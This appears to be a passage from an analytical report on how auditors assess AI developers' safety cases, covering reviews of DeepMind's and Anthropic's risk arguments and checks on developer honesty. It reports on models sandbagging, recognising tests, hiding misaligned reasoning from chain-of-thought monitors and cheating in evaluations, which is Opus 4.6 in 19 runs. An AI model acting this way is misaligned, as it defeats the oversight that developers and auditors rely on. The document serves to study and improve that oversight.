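They then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with the power to change an important system made a bad change that the ordinary checks didn't stop, and no one had to hide anything for this to happen. A model that writes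 code for Google could be in the same position.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe by their definition. That one case is enough to refute DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. A defender of DeepMind could reasonably reply that both incidents were accidents, that a scheming model would need oversight to fail at the moment it acted, and that sabotage may be easier to spot than an honest mistake. But this reply depends on a different premise from the one DeepMind stated.

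A model could also disguise sabotage as a mistake, which takes some stealth but perhaps less than the most skilled humans have. It might get many chances. If code review catches 99% of harmful changes, a model that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, unless the ones that reviewers catch expose it. The counterexamples are therefore consistent with a scheming model needing some stealth, but they give good reason to think that DeepMind set the required level too high.

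The awareness half of premise 1 also had little support. DeepMind cited two papers as evidence that experts think severe harm requires situational awareness, and others on how much of it a model would need. The reviewers concluded that these papers show awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. None of them shows that "basic" awareness, which DeepMind never defined precisely, is the minimum for severe harm.

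### Weighing the test results

For premise 2, the reviewers used confirmation theory, which compares how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The larger the ratio, the more the result supports the claim. They reported their judgements in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who applied the method found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

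| Claim | How strongly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderately |
| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderately |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| Gemini fails the awareness tasks | Moderately |
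| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

Gemini did badly on most of the tasks, which gives moderate support to the narrow claim that it does not reliably show these abilities in tests like DeepMind's. But the safety case needs a claim about deployment, where the model may have better tools, longer memory and weaker supervision. The reviewers found only weak support for that claim.

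Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model has to find a chance to misbehave, remove the traces and avoid detection afterwards. In the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. A very stealthy model should have done better at both than Gemini did. The customer support test is weaker evidence about stealth, because a model could also fail it through poor planning. Models succeeded 35–56% of the time in a test of whether they could influence people's decisions unnoticed. The reviewers counted this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, though they thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

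Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file, and the reviewers estimated that the set contained about three distinct tests. Such overlap makes repeated failures weaker evidence that a model lacks awareness. Suppose that a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail a test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would then favour the claim that Gemini lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048 to 1, while three would favour it by only 8 to 1. An auditor who started with 50% confidence in that claim would end up above 99.9% in the first case and at 89% in the second.

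A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. DeepMind acknowledged this risk, but the reviewers found that the company had neither ruled it out nor taken steps to reduce it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models in simulated scenarios sometimes correctly recognised that they were in a test, which typically led them to act more safely. Recognising a test is a form of situational awareness that the configuration-file tasks don't measure. This finding does not show that Gemini failed DeepMind's tests on purpose, since behaving well under observation is different from hiding an ability.

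### Arguing the opposite

The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that a disaster will happen.

One counter-case consists of six arguments based on the doubts about the tests, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. The reviewers can rely on an "or" here, despite having criticised DeepMind for doing so, because the burden of proof is on the company. DeepMind needs more than a single strength to establish its safety case, but one serious gap can defeat it.

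Another counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. Human reviewers get tired, face deadlines and come to trust a system that is usually right. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken that oversight. The remaining counter-case, that testing a product cannot replace evidence about the organisation behind it, is more about DeepMind's priorities.

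Counter-cases are useful because a decision-maker can't tell from a list of 20 defeaters which ones threaten the conclusion. They also give the developer a specific argument to answer. DeepMind's answer could have changed some findings, but the project had only one round.

### Research exercise or justification for release?

Barrett and colleagues praise much of DeepMind's work. They call the tests thoughtful, commend the company for making them public, and say it is unusually open about the case's structure and weaknesses. DeepMind also claimed that the model was unable to scheme dangerously, which avoided the harder task of proving that it was aligned. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

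The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have meant it to meet. If DeepMind wrote it as a research exercise, many of the reviewers' complaints are better read as suggestions for the next version, because an exploratory paper can reasonably leave out a hazard log or an exact definition of internal deployment.

However, Google later relied on the argument. In November 2025, outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google responded that this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The same report described this approach as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. An auditor is right to hold an argument to a higher standard once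 a company uses it to discount a worrying result.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has since given the two abilities a more formal role. It sets a threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Models that reach it get regular risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google. The framework requires a full safety case only at its higher, "critical" thresholds. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new definition notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has a chapter on loss of control with separate sections on threat models, scope and key assumptions, all of which the reviewers had asked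 developers to set out.

### Evidence about competence, but hardly any about honesty

Sorting the reviewers' findings into competence, benevolence and integrity is an interpretation, because they judged the argument and did not rate DeepMind on those qualities. Most of the findings bear on competence, because a published argument shows how its authors reason. DeepMind's researchers designed some informative tests and identified half of the listed defeaters. But they left central terms undefined, offered little evidence for an important premise and wrote nine tests that measured much the same thing.

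Even this evidence is incomplete. The reviewers did not see a full hazard analysis or a description of the oversight system, but DeepMind may have had both and not published them.

Honesty is much harder to judge from the text. DeepMind cited one paper for the importance of situational awareness without mentioning that the same paper describes alignment failures that don't require it. This could have been selective quotation or an innocent omission. Disclosing ten defeaters doesn't prove candor, because a dishonest company could disclose ten familiar doubts and leave out a more important one. The reviewers had no complete list of test runs, so they could not check whether DeepMind had dropped an inconvenient result. They also could not check whether it chose its pass marks, which it called "somewhat arbitrary", before or after seeing the scores. Answering such questions requires access to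 information the company has not published.

Public records can sometimes raise doubts about a developer's integrity that its safety argument would not reveal. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. The delay later led British lawmakers to write a public letter, which Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat such commitments as optional. To find this problem, an auditor would have to compare the company's promises with its publication dates, because checking whether the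 stealth tests support the safety claim would not reveal it.

This kind of review also works only if the developer publishes enough to examine. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a quick summary. Barrett and colleagues worry that criticism like theirs could discourage companies from publishing safety cases. They suggest that when a developer has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

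## Testing the evidence: METR's scoring of Anthropic's risk reports

When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it can examine unpublished evidence as well as the reasoning. It published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026 and used much the same scoring method in each.

### How the scoring works

METR picks out the claims that carry the developer's argument and asks three questions about each:

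- Adequacy of information: did the developer explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily have removed an ambiguity by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- Agreement: does METR think that strong evidence supports the claim, counting evidence from outside the report?

Under the first two headings, METR lists the problems it found and grades them. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably lead METR to reject the key conclusion. Each claim gets the rating of its worst issue, so a claim counts as "sufficient" as long as none of its issues is worse than minor.

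METR can agree with a claim and still give the reasoning behind it a low score. Suppose Heron's developer claimed that the model could not coach a beginner and offered only its sales staff's opinion as evidence. If METR had watched fifty beginners fail with Heron's help, it would agree with the claim but rate the reasoning as poor.

METR grades an issue by its effect on the conclusion, so it can grade the same flaw as critical when the report is the only evidence, but only as significant when METR has other reasons to agree with the conclusion. A reader who sees no critical issues may therefore think better of the report than METR does.

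### Sixteen claims about Claude Opus 4

The first of the three, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR rated 16 claims. Three were overall conclusions, ten concerned the nine ways that sabotage could set up a later catastrophe, and three were general claims about the model:

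| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

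METR agreed with the other 13 claims and found no critical issues.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in its chain of thought, where monitors would probably notice it. METR replied that simple deception might not need a written plan. A model could learn during training to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, without writing down that it had noticed one. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. It was more concerned because Anthropic had disclosed, in its answers to METR's assurance checklist, limited training pressure of a kind that could teach a model to hide such reasoning.

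This objection also weakens the claim about dangerous goals, because Anthropic's evidence for it came largely from the model's behaviour in tests. If Opus 4 could recognise a test without showing it, its good behaviour there would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR still thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to sabotage safety research or poison training data. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a model that fails at complex tasks might still manage a simple act of sabotage.

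An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of those 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic addressed some by changing the report and others by giving METR more information.

The lower count shows that the document improved, but the model did not change. METR also helped improve the document by pointing out the problems. An auditor judging a developer's competence should therefore give more weight to the first draft, which shows what the company's own staff had missed, and can use the revisions to judge how well the company responds to criticism. METR made this easier in 2026, when it began publishing a review of the report as first received alongside a review of the revised version. It recommends that readers use the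 review of the original.

### The March review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But even in the revised report, METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 7 of 15 claims, compared with 3 of 16 in October. It agreed outright with 10 of the 15 claims, compared with 14 of the 16 in October.

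METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic. First, it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests would catch a misaligned model, partly because the model might recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways those tests missed. While measuring the model's abilities, METR caught it cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, the only one of the 15 claims to get that rating.

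Second, METR thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities.

Anthropic's revisions removed two significant and six minor issues, but both major disagreements remained. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

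### How the survey result changed

The survey mattered even more in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the danger that AI could automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic reasoned that if models could do this, technology might advance fast enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or humanity might lose control of AI. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D in key fields.

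Automated tests could no longer support this claim. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of AI research tasks, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document published with the model, that it based its decision primarily on the staff survey.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks). The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result looked more reassuring at each stage:

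| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 people chose "unlikely", 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted those five | 15 people said "unlikely" and one never directly answered the question |
| System card | 0 of 16 believed the model could become a replacement, though the card also disclosed the five original answers |
| Risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |

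The risk report's summary overstated the result in three ways. It counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which would justify excluding the answer but not counting it as reassuring. The summary also reported "less than 50% likely" as disbelief, although someone who put the chance at 45% would have had to choose "unlikely". And it left out the word "modest", so readers could think that staff had considered much bigger improvements to the scaffolding.

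METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states more accurately that one participant did not directly answer and that, after follow-up, the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR originally rated the miscounted answer as a significant issue and the missing "modest" as a minor one. It dropped both from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct them.

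### What the survey could support

Even an accurate summary would not have established that the risk was very low. The most basic problem is that the lowest answer on the form covered both a 40% chance and a 0.1% chance. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%, and surveying 1,600 people would not have helped.

"Below 50%" can be far from "very low". Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as an example threshold. If the chance that Opus 4.6 can replace a researcher could be as high as 50%, then to meet it Anthropic would also have to show that a model with that ability had less than a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic offered no such estimate and wrote that it had no consensus on how likely this kind of harm is. METR rated the coarse answers as a significant issue and suggested adding an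 option such as "very unlikely (<1%)" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the chance accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effects on their work, and especially of their guesses about how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools. Some of Anthropic's respondents had used earlier versions of Opus 4.6, and their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs may explain part of that range, but answers that vary so much are hard to treat as measurements of the model.

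Several smaller flaws made a reassuring answer more likely. The survey's title and opening lines stated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which the company's framework requires stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do. It also considered the sample small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree (at 95% confidence), and Anthropic had not chosen these 16 at random.

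Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, which can bias a result even if nobody feels pressured. For example, ten employees might think a replacement unlikely and six think it likely, but two in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the first count is still ten to six. If the company then checks only the six "likely" answers, it corrects two mistakes and gets twelve to four, which is further from the truth. Checking everyone, or a random few from each side, would have avoided this.

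Even a perfect survey would have left two other problems. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that couldn't automate AI research presumably couldn't automate weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

Anthropic also treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously before then, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction. A survey about replacing a whole employee could miss that danger, since a model might do most of a researcher's work and still be a poor replacement for one.

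### A true conclusion that the report did not establish

METR's finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion was only half of its verdict. It also thought the conclusion was right, a view it reached by adding further evidence to what Anthropic had published:

| Evidence considered | METR's position |
|---|---|
| The original risk report alone | It would probably disagree that the risk was very low |
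| The report plus what Anthropic shared privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes and data on its use inside the company | The risk looked lower, but METR still needed outside evidence |
| All of this plus METR's own tests and months of public use | It agreed that the risk was very low |

METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough.

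An auditor should judge separately whether the report's conclusion is true and whether the report established it. The first matters to anyone deciding what to do about Opus 4.6, and the second to anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report. If a company runs the same survey on ten models, staff always answer "unlikely", and only the tenth model is dangerous, the survey will have been right nine times without ever distinguishing a safe model from a dangerous one.

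Some of METR's strongest evidence was that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating dangerous research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it released the model. A developer that relies on such evidence is in effect testing the model on the public, and if Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, those months of use might have revealed it only by causing harm.

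The method also matters more as models improve, because there is less room for error. According to Webull (2026), by August Anthropic had raised its risk rating for automated R&D from very low to low, and was less confident because its tests were becoming too easy for its models.

Reporting only one of the two judgements would mislead people. If METR had written only that it agreed, Anthropic could have cited this as approval of its method. Readers told only that the evidence was inadequate might have concluded that the model was dangerous.

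### Poor method or wishful thinking?

METR did not rate Anthropic's competence or integrity, so sorting its findings this way is an interpretation. Some of them look like plain weaknesses of method, while others could equally reflect a wish for a favourable answer:

| Finding | What it suggests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic told METR that its test of secret sabotage had flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at sabotage than reported | Weak competence | The error made the model look more dangerous, which did not help Anthropic |
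| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as an early indicator | Weak competence | It stated the assumption openly, where any reader could challenge it |
| The lowest answer was "<50%" | Either | An inexperienced survey writer could easily do this, but it let people with serious doubts count as reassuring |
| The wording pointed towards a low-risk answer | Either | The writer may only have been explaining the survey's purpose |
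| Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Either | It is natural to check surprising answers, but reassuring ones can be mistaken too |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Either | It may have been careless, or too ready to believe that the person agreed |

All five flaws in the survey and its summary, counting the missing "modest", favoured the reassuring conclusion. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, all five would favour the company only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). This exaggerates the case against Anthropic, because the flaws were not independent and METR was looking for places where the company had understated the risk. Still, the pattern is a reason to look more closely, though people can lean towards the answer they hope for without being dishonest.

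The case that Anthropic deliberately concealed information is weak. Anthropic disclosed the five original answers in the system card, sent METR the survey questions and told METR about the person who never answered. It also let METR's review appear without redactions, although it had the right to veto it. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report.

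When the system card came out, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for "groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey. In March, METR also thought the follow-ups might have pressured the five respondents to change their answers, but it was very unsure how much this mattered. Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

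By May, after Anthropic had described the conversations in more detail, METR saw no reason to think the company had strongly pressed the five to give lower-risk answers. It rated the follow-ups as a minor issue, though it noted people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. METR's reading deserves more weight than outsiders' suspicions because METR had seen more of the evidence. But it had received only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, so it could not check how the company had worded the question or what the five had answered.

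## Testing the developer's honesty: checklists, interviews and private records

METR had to take Anthropic's word about those five conversations. When METR announced its 2025 review of the pilot sabotage report, it said it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. It added that its practices at the time "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

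Auditors can rely less on the developer's good faith by getting its assurances in writing, questioning its staff separately, comparing its public documents with its private ones, and comparing its promises with its conduct. A dishonest developer could defeat any one of these checks, but using more of them increases the number of people who have to keep the same secret.

### Written assurances

An assurance checklist is a list of assumptions that the auditor asks the developer to confirm or deny in writing. METR first used one in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR had concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, partly because of an AI review of the model's written reasoning. But written reasoning is good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and an outsider testing the finished model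 may not be able to tell whether this has happened. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

For the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, METR gave Anthropic a similar list of ten assumptions and asked it to explain each answer briefly. These are five of them, in simplified form:

| Assumption | What the auditor could get wrong if it is false |
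|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its ability to act alone or do AI research | The model scores low, but the ability may come back with further training |
| METR knows about every innovation that substantially affects the model's dangerous abilities, such as a notepad shared by many copies | METR assesses a weaker system than the one the company uses |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next | The model could work out something complicated without writing it down |
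| Nobody penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning | The reasoning looks innocent whether or not the model is |
| Nobody saw the model do badly in tests on purpose, and the company ran monitoring that should have caught this | Low scores may reflect the model's choice and not its ability |

The checklist makes it harder for the developer to stay silent. If the company behind Heron never mentions that it penalised the model for writing about deception, it can later call this an oversight, whereas a written denial lets the auditor show that it made a false statement. Someone at the company also has to find out the answer, which can reveal problems that nobody was hiding.

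The wording of checklist items matters a great deal. Another item requires the company to confirm that there are "no known reasons" to think the model's test performance is particularly misleading. A company could truthfully confirm this without ever having looked for reasons. The item about the model doing badly on purpose is harder to evade because the company must also confirm that it ran suitable monitoring. Auditors would do well to word every item that way.

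A dishonest company can still lie, or have somebody who doesn't know the facts answer the checklist. Publishing the answers would make this riskier, since a former employee might recognise a false one. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or disclose which assumptions the company had confirmed. It asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would allow anyone who knew that one was false to object.

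### The answer that Anthropic corrected

In one of its answers, Anthropic initially indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might affect monitoring.

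A model that loses reward for writing "I will cheat here" can stop cheating, or it can keep cheating and stop writing about it. Either change makes its reasoning look better, so the developer can't easily tell which has happened.

Suppose a deceptive version of Heron writes down its plans in 1 of every 100 tasks, and a monitor always notices when it does. The chance of seeing nothing suspicious in 500 tasks is below 1%, so a clean record is strong evidence that Heron is not deceptive. Now suppose that training has taught it to write down its plans in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks, though it deceives people as often as before. The chance of a clean record rises to 95%, so the record provides almost no evidence. These rates are invented, but they show why an auditor who wrongly believed that the pressure was negligible could be far too reassured by the same transcripts.

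The correction affected METR's review by adding to its concern about deceptive reasoning that Opus 4 might never write down. Anthropic later published information about such pressures on Opus 4 and two other models and suggested steps to reduce them in future models.

The episode reflects badly on Anthropic's competence, since the company gave METR a wrong or at least overconfident answer about how it had trained its own model. But Anthropic then looked properly, reported a result that weakened its own case and changed the document, all of which suggests integrity. This is an interpretation, as METR did not grade Anthropic on either quality. Someone at the company may also have hoped the first answer would pass and corrected it only when METR persisted, though METR's reference to miscommunication makes an honest mistake more likely.

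METR asked for further detail in five areas, and one of those requests led to this correction. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the other answers would have changed under the same questioning. An auditor could estimate this by choosing a few checklist answers at random and asking for the underlying records. But records would not settle every question. Anthropic also shared estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and METR could not directly verify them.

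### Interviews with staff

After reading the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. If the company has misrepresented something, an employee who knows the facts but not the official answer may give a different account.

Anthropic posted an open call on Slack, its internal messaging system, for volunteers who knew the relevant subjects. METR could contact the volunteers privately and could also approach other employees. By the time it published its review, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers.

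One interview can confirm very little. If one in ten of the relevant staff knows something that contradicts the company's answers, and would mention it, interviewing one of them at random has a 10% chance of revealing it. The auditor would need 29 such interviews for a 95% chance. METR held about fifteen interviews in its autumn 2026 assessment at Anthropic, which would give a 79% chance on the same assumptions, although those interviews were mainly about how much AI was speeding up research.

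Volunteers are also not a random sample. People who think well of their employer may be more willing to volunteer, and a dishonest company could encourage loyal staff to come forward or coach them beforehand. METR's right to approach other employees is therefore an important safeguard. A company can also make interviews less revealing by telling each team only what that team needs to know. In the Heron example, the colleague who read only the manager's summary would sincerely tell an auditor that testing had raised no major concerns, so the auditor has to interview the tester who recorded the 4 dangerous answers.

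METR's two requests to Anthropic also conflicted. If all employees can read the checklist answers, more people can spot a mistake, but fewer can later describe the facts without having seen the official version. An auditor can get both benefits by interviewing employees before circulating the answers.

Auditors can also check a developer's account against what other outside evaluators have seen. During the 2025 review, METR got permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among its current evaluators. If their contracts let them compare notes, they could more easily catch a company that gave them conflicting answers.

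### Whistleblowing channels

Interviews depend on the auditor asking the right person the right question. A whistleblowing channel lets an employee raise a problem that the auditor hasn't thought to ask about. The channel can fail if staff don't know about it, if complaints go to the managers responsible for the problem, or if people who complain lose their jobs.

METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of "RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations". The RSP (Responsible Scaling Policy) is Anthropic's safety framework.

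As METR summarised it, this answer was narrower than the question. An employee could complain that the system card was misleading without alleging that anyone had broken the framework. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding such a complaint, but when a company answers a slightly different question, an auditor should notice and ask again. It would also help to know how many complaints of any kind the channel had received, because zero complaints at a company with thousands of decisions to argue about might mean that nobody uses the channel.

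Employees' silence is better evidence that nothing is wrong when they feel safe speaking up. Suppose five employees know about a serious problem and each has a 30% chance of telling an auditor. The auditor then has an 83% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 23%, and hearing nothing is no longer very reassuring.

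### Three dismissals at OpenAI

This concern arose in practice around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR during its own investigation of the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

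OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but it did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

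The three published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave individual accounts on social media. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' behaviour monitorable, and the letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

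In the letter, the three denied wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They warned that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. The accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could sincerely think that sharing something with an auditor was part of the job while the company's rules prohibited it. The reason Wang reported has no apparent connection with METR, which makes a single explanation for all three dismissals less likely.

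Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, employees who know only that METR's contact says he lost his job over how he talked to METR may say less to the next auditor. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling staff in writing what they may share with auditors and whom to ask when unsure. Before they start, auditors could ask for such a rule and for a promise that the company will tell them, in confidence if necessary, why it dismissed or reassigned anyone who worked with them.

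The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside access. OpenAI has not ended that work. In November it announced embedded assessments by four organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz asked whether those agreements provide access as broad as Altman promised.

### Public and private versions of one report

A developer often writes a public version of a risk report and a fuller internal one. An auditor who reads both can tell whether the public version leaves out only secrets or also bad news. For the 2025 pilot report, METR checked that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred and judged whether the stated reasons were fair. It found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how Opus 4 differed from its other models, to replace part of what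 it had withheld.

The August 2026 report was a harder test, because some of the difference was in the wording. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this as the company's view that its work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

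*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

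These figures describe how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is a different measure, because it covers all causes of the change, not just speedups from AI.

The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. If Anthropic privately saw, say, a 35% chance that the factor was already above two, "not yet" concealed that chance from readers. The published report also understated reservations in the survey of 16 employees. Two cases are not many, and METR was looking for problems, but an auditor should check Anthropic's summaries against its underlying documents with particular care.

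Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It says it therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote in November that he agreed with much of what METR had found. He thought AI was speeding up the company's work, though exactly how much was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but defended them by repeating Anthropic's argument that rivals could use the details.

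This is a reasonable defence of withholding the data, but it explains the wording less well, because a rival would learn very little from reading "roughly two" in place of "not yet by a factor of 2". A busy writer might have shortened a complicated paragraph without considering what the cut left out, or someone might have preferred the more reassuring phrase. We can't tell which from the two texts alone.

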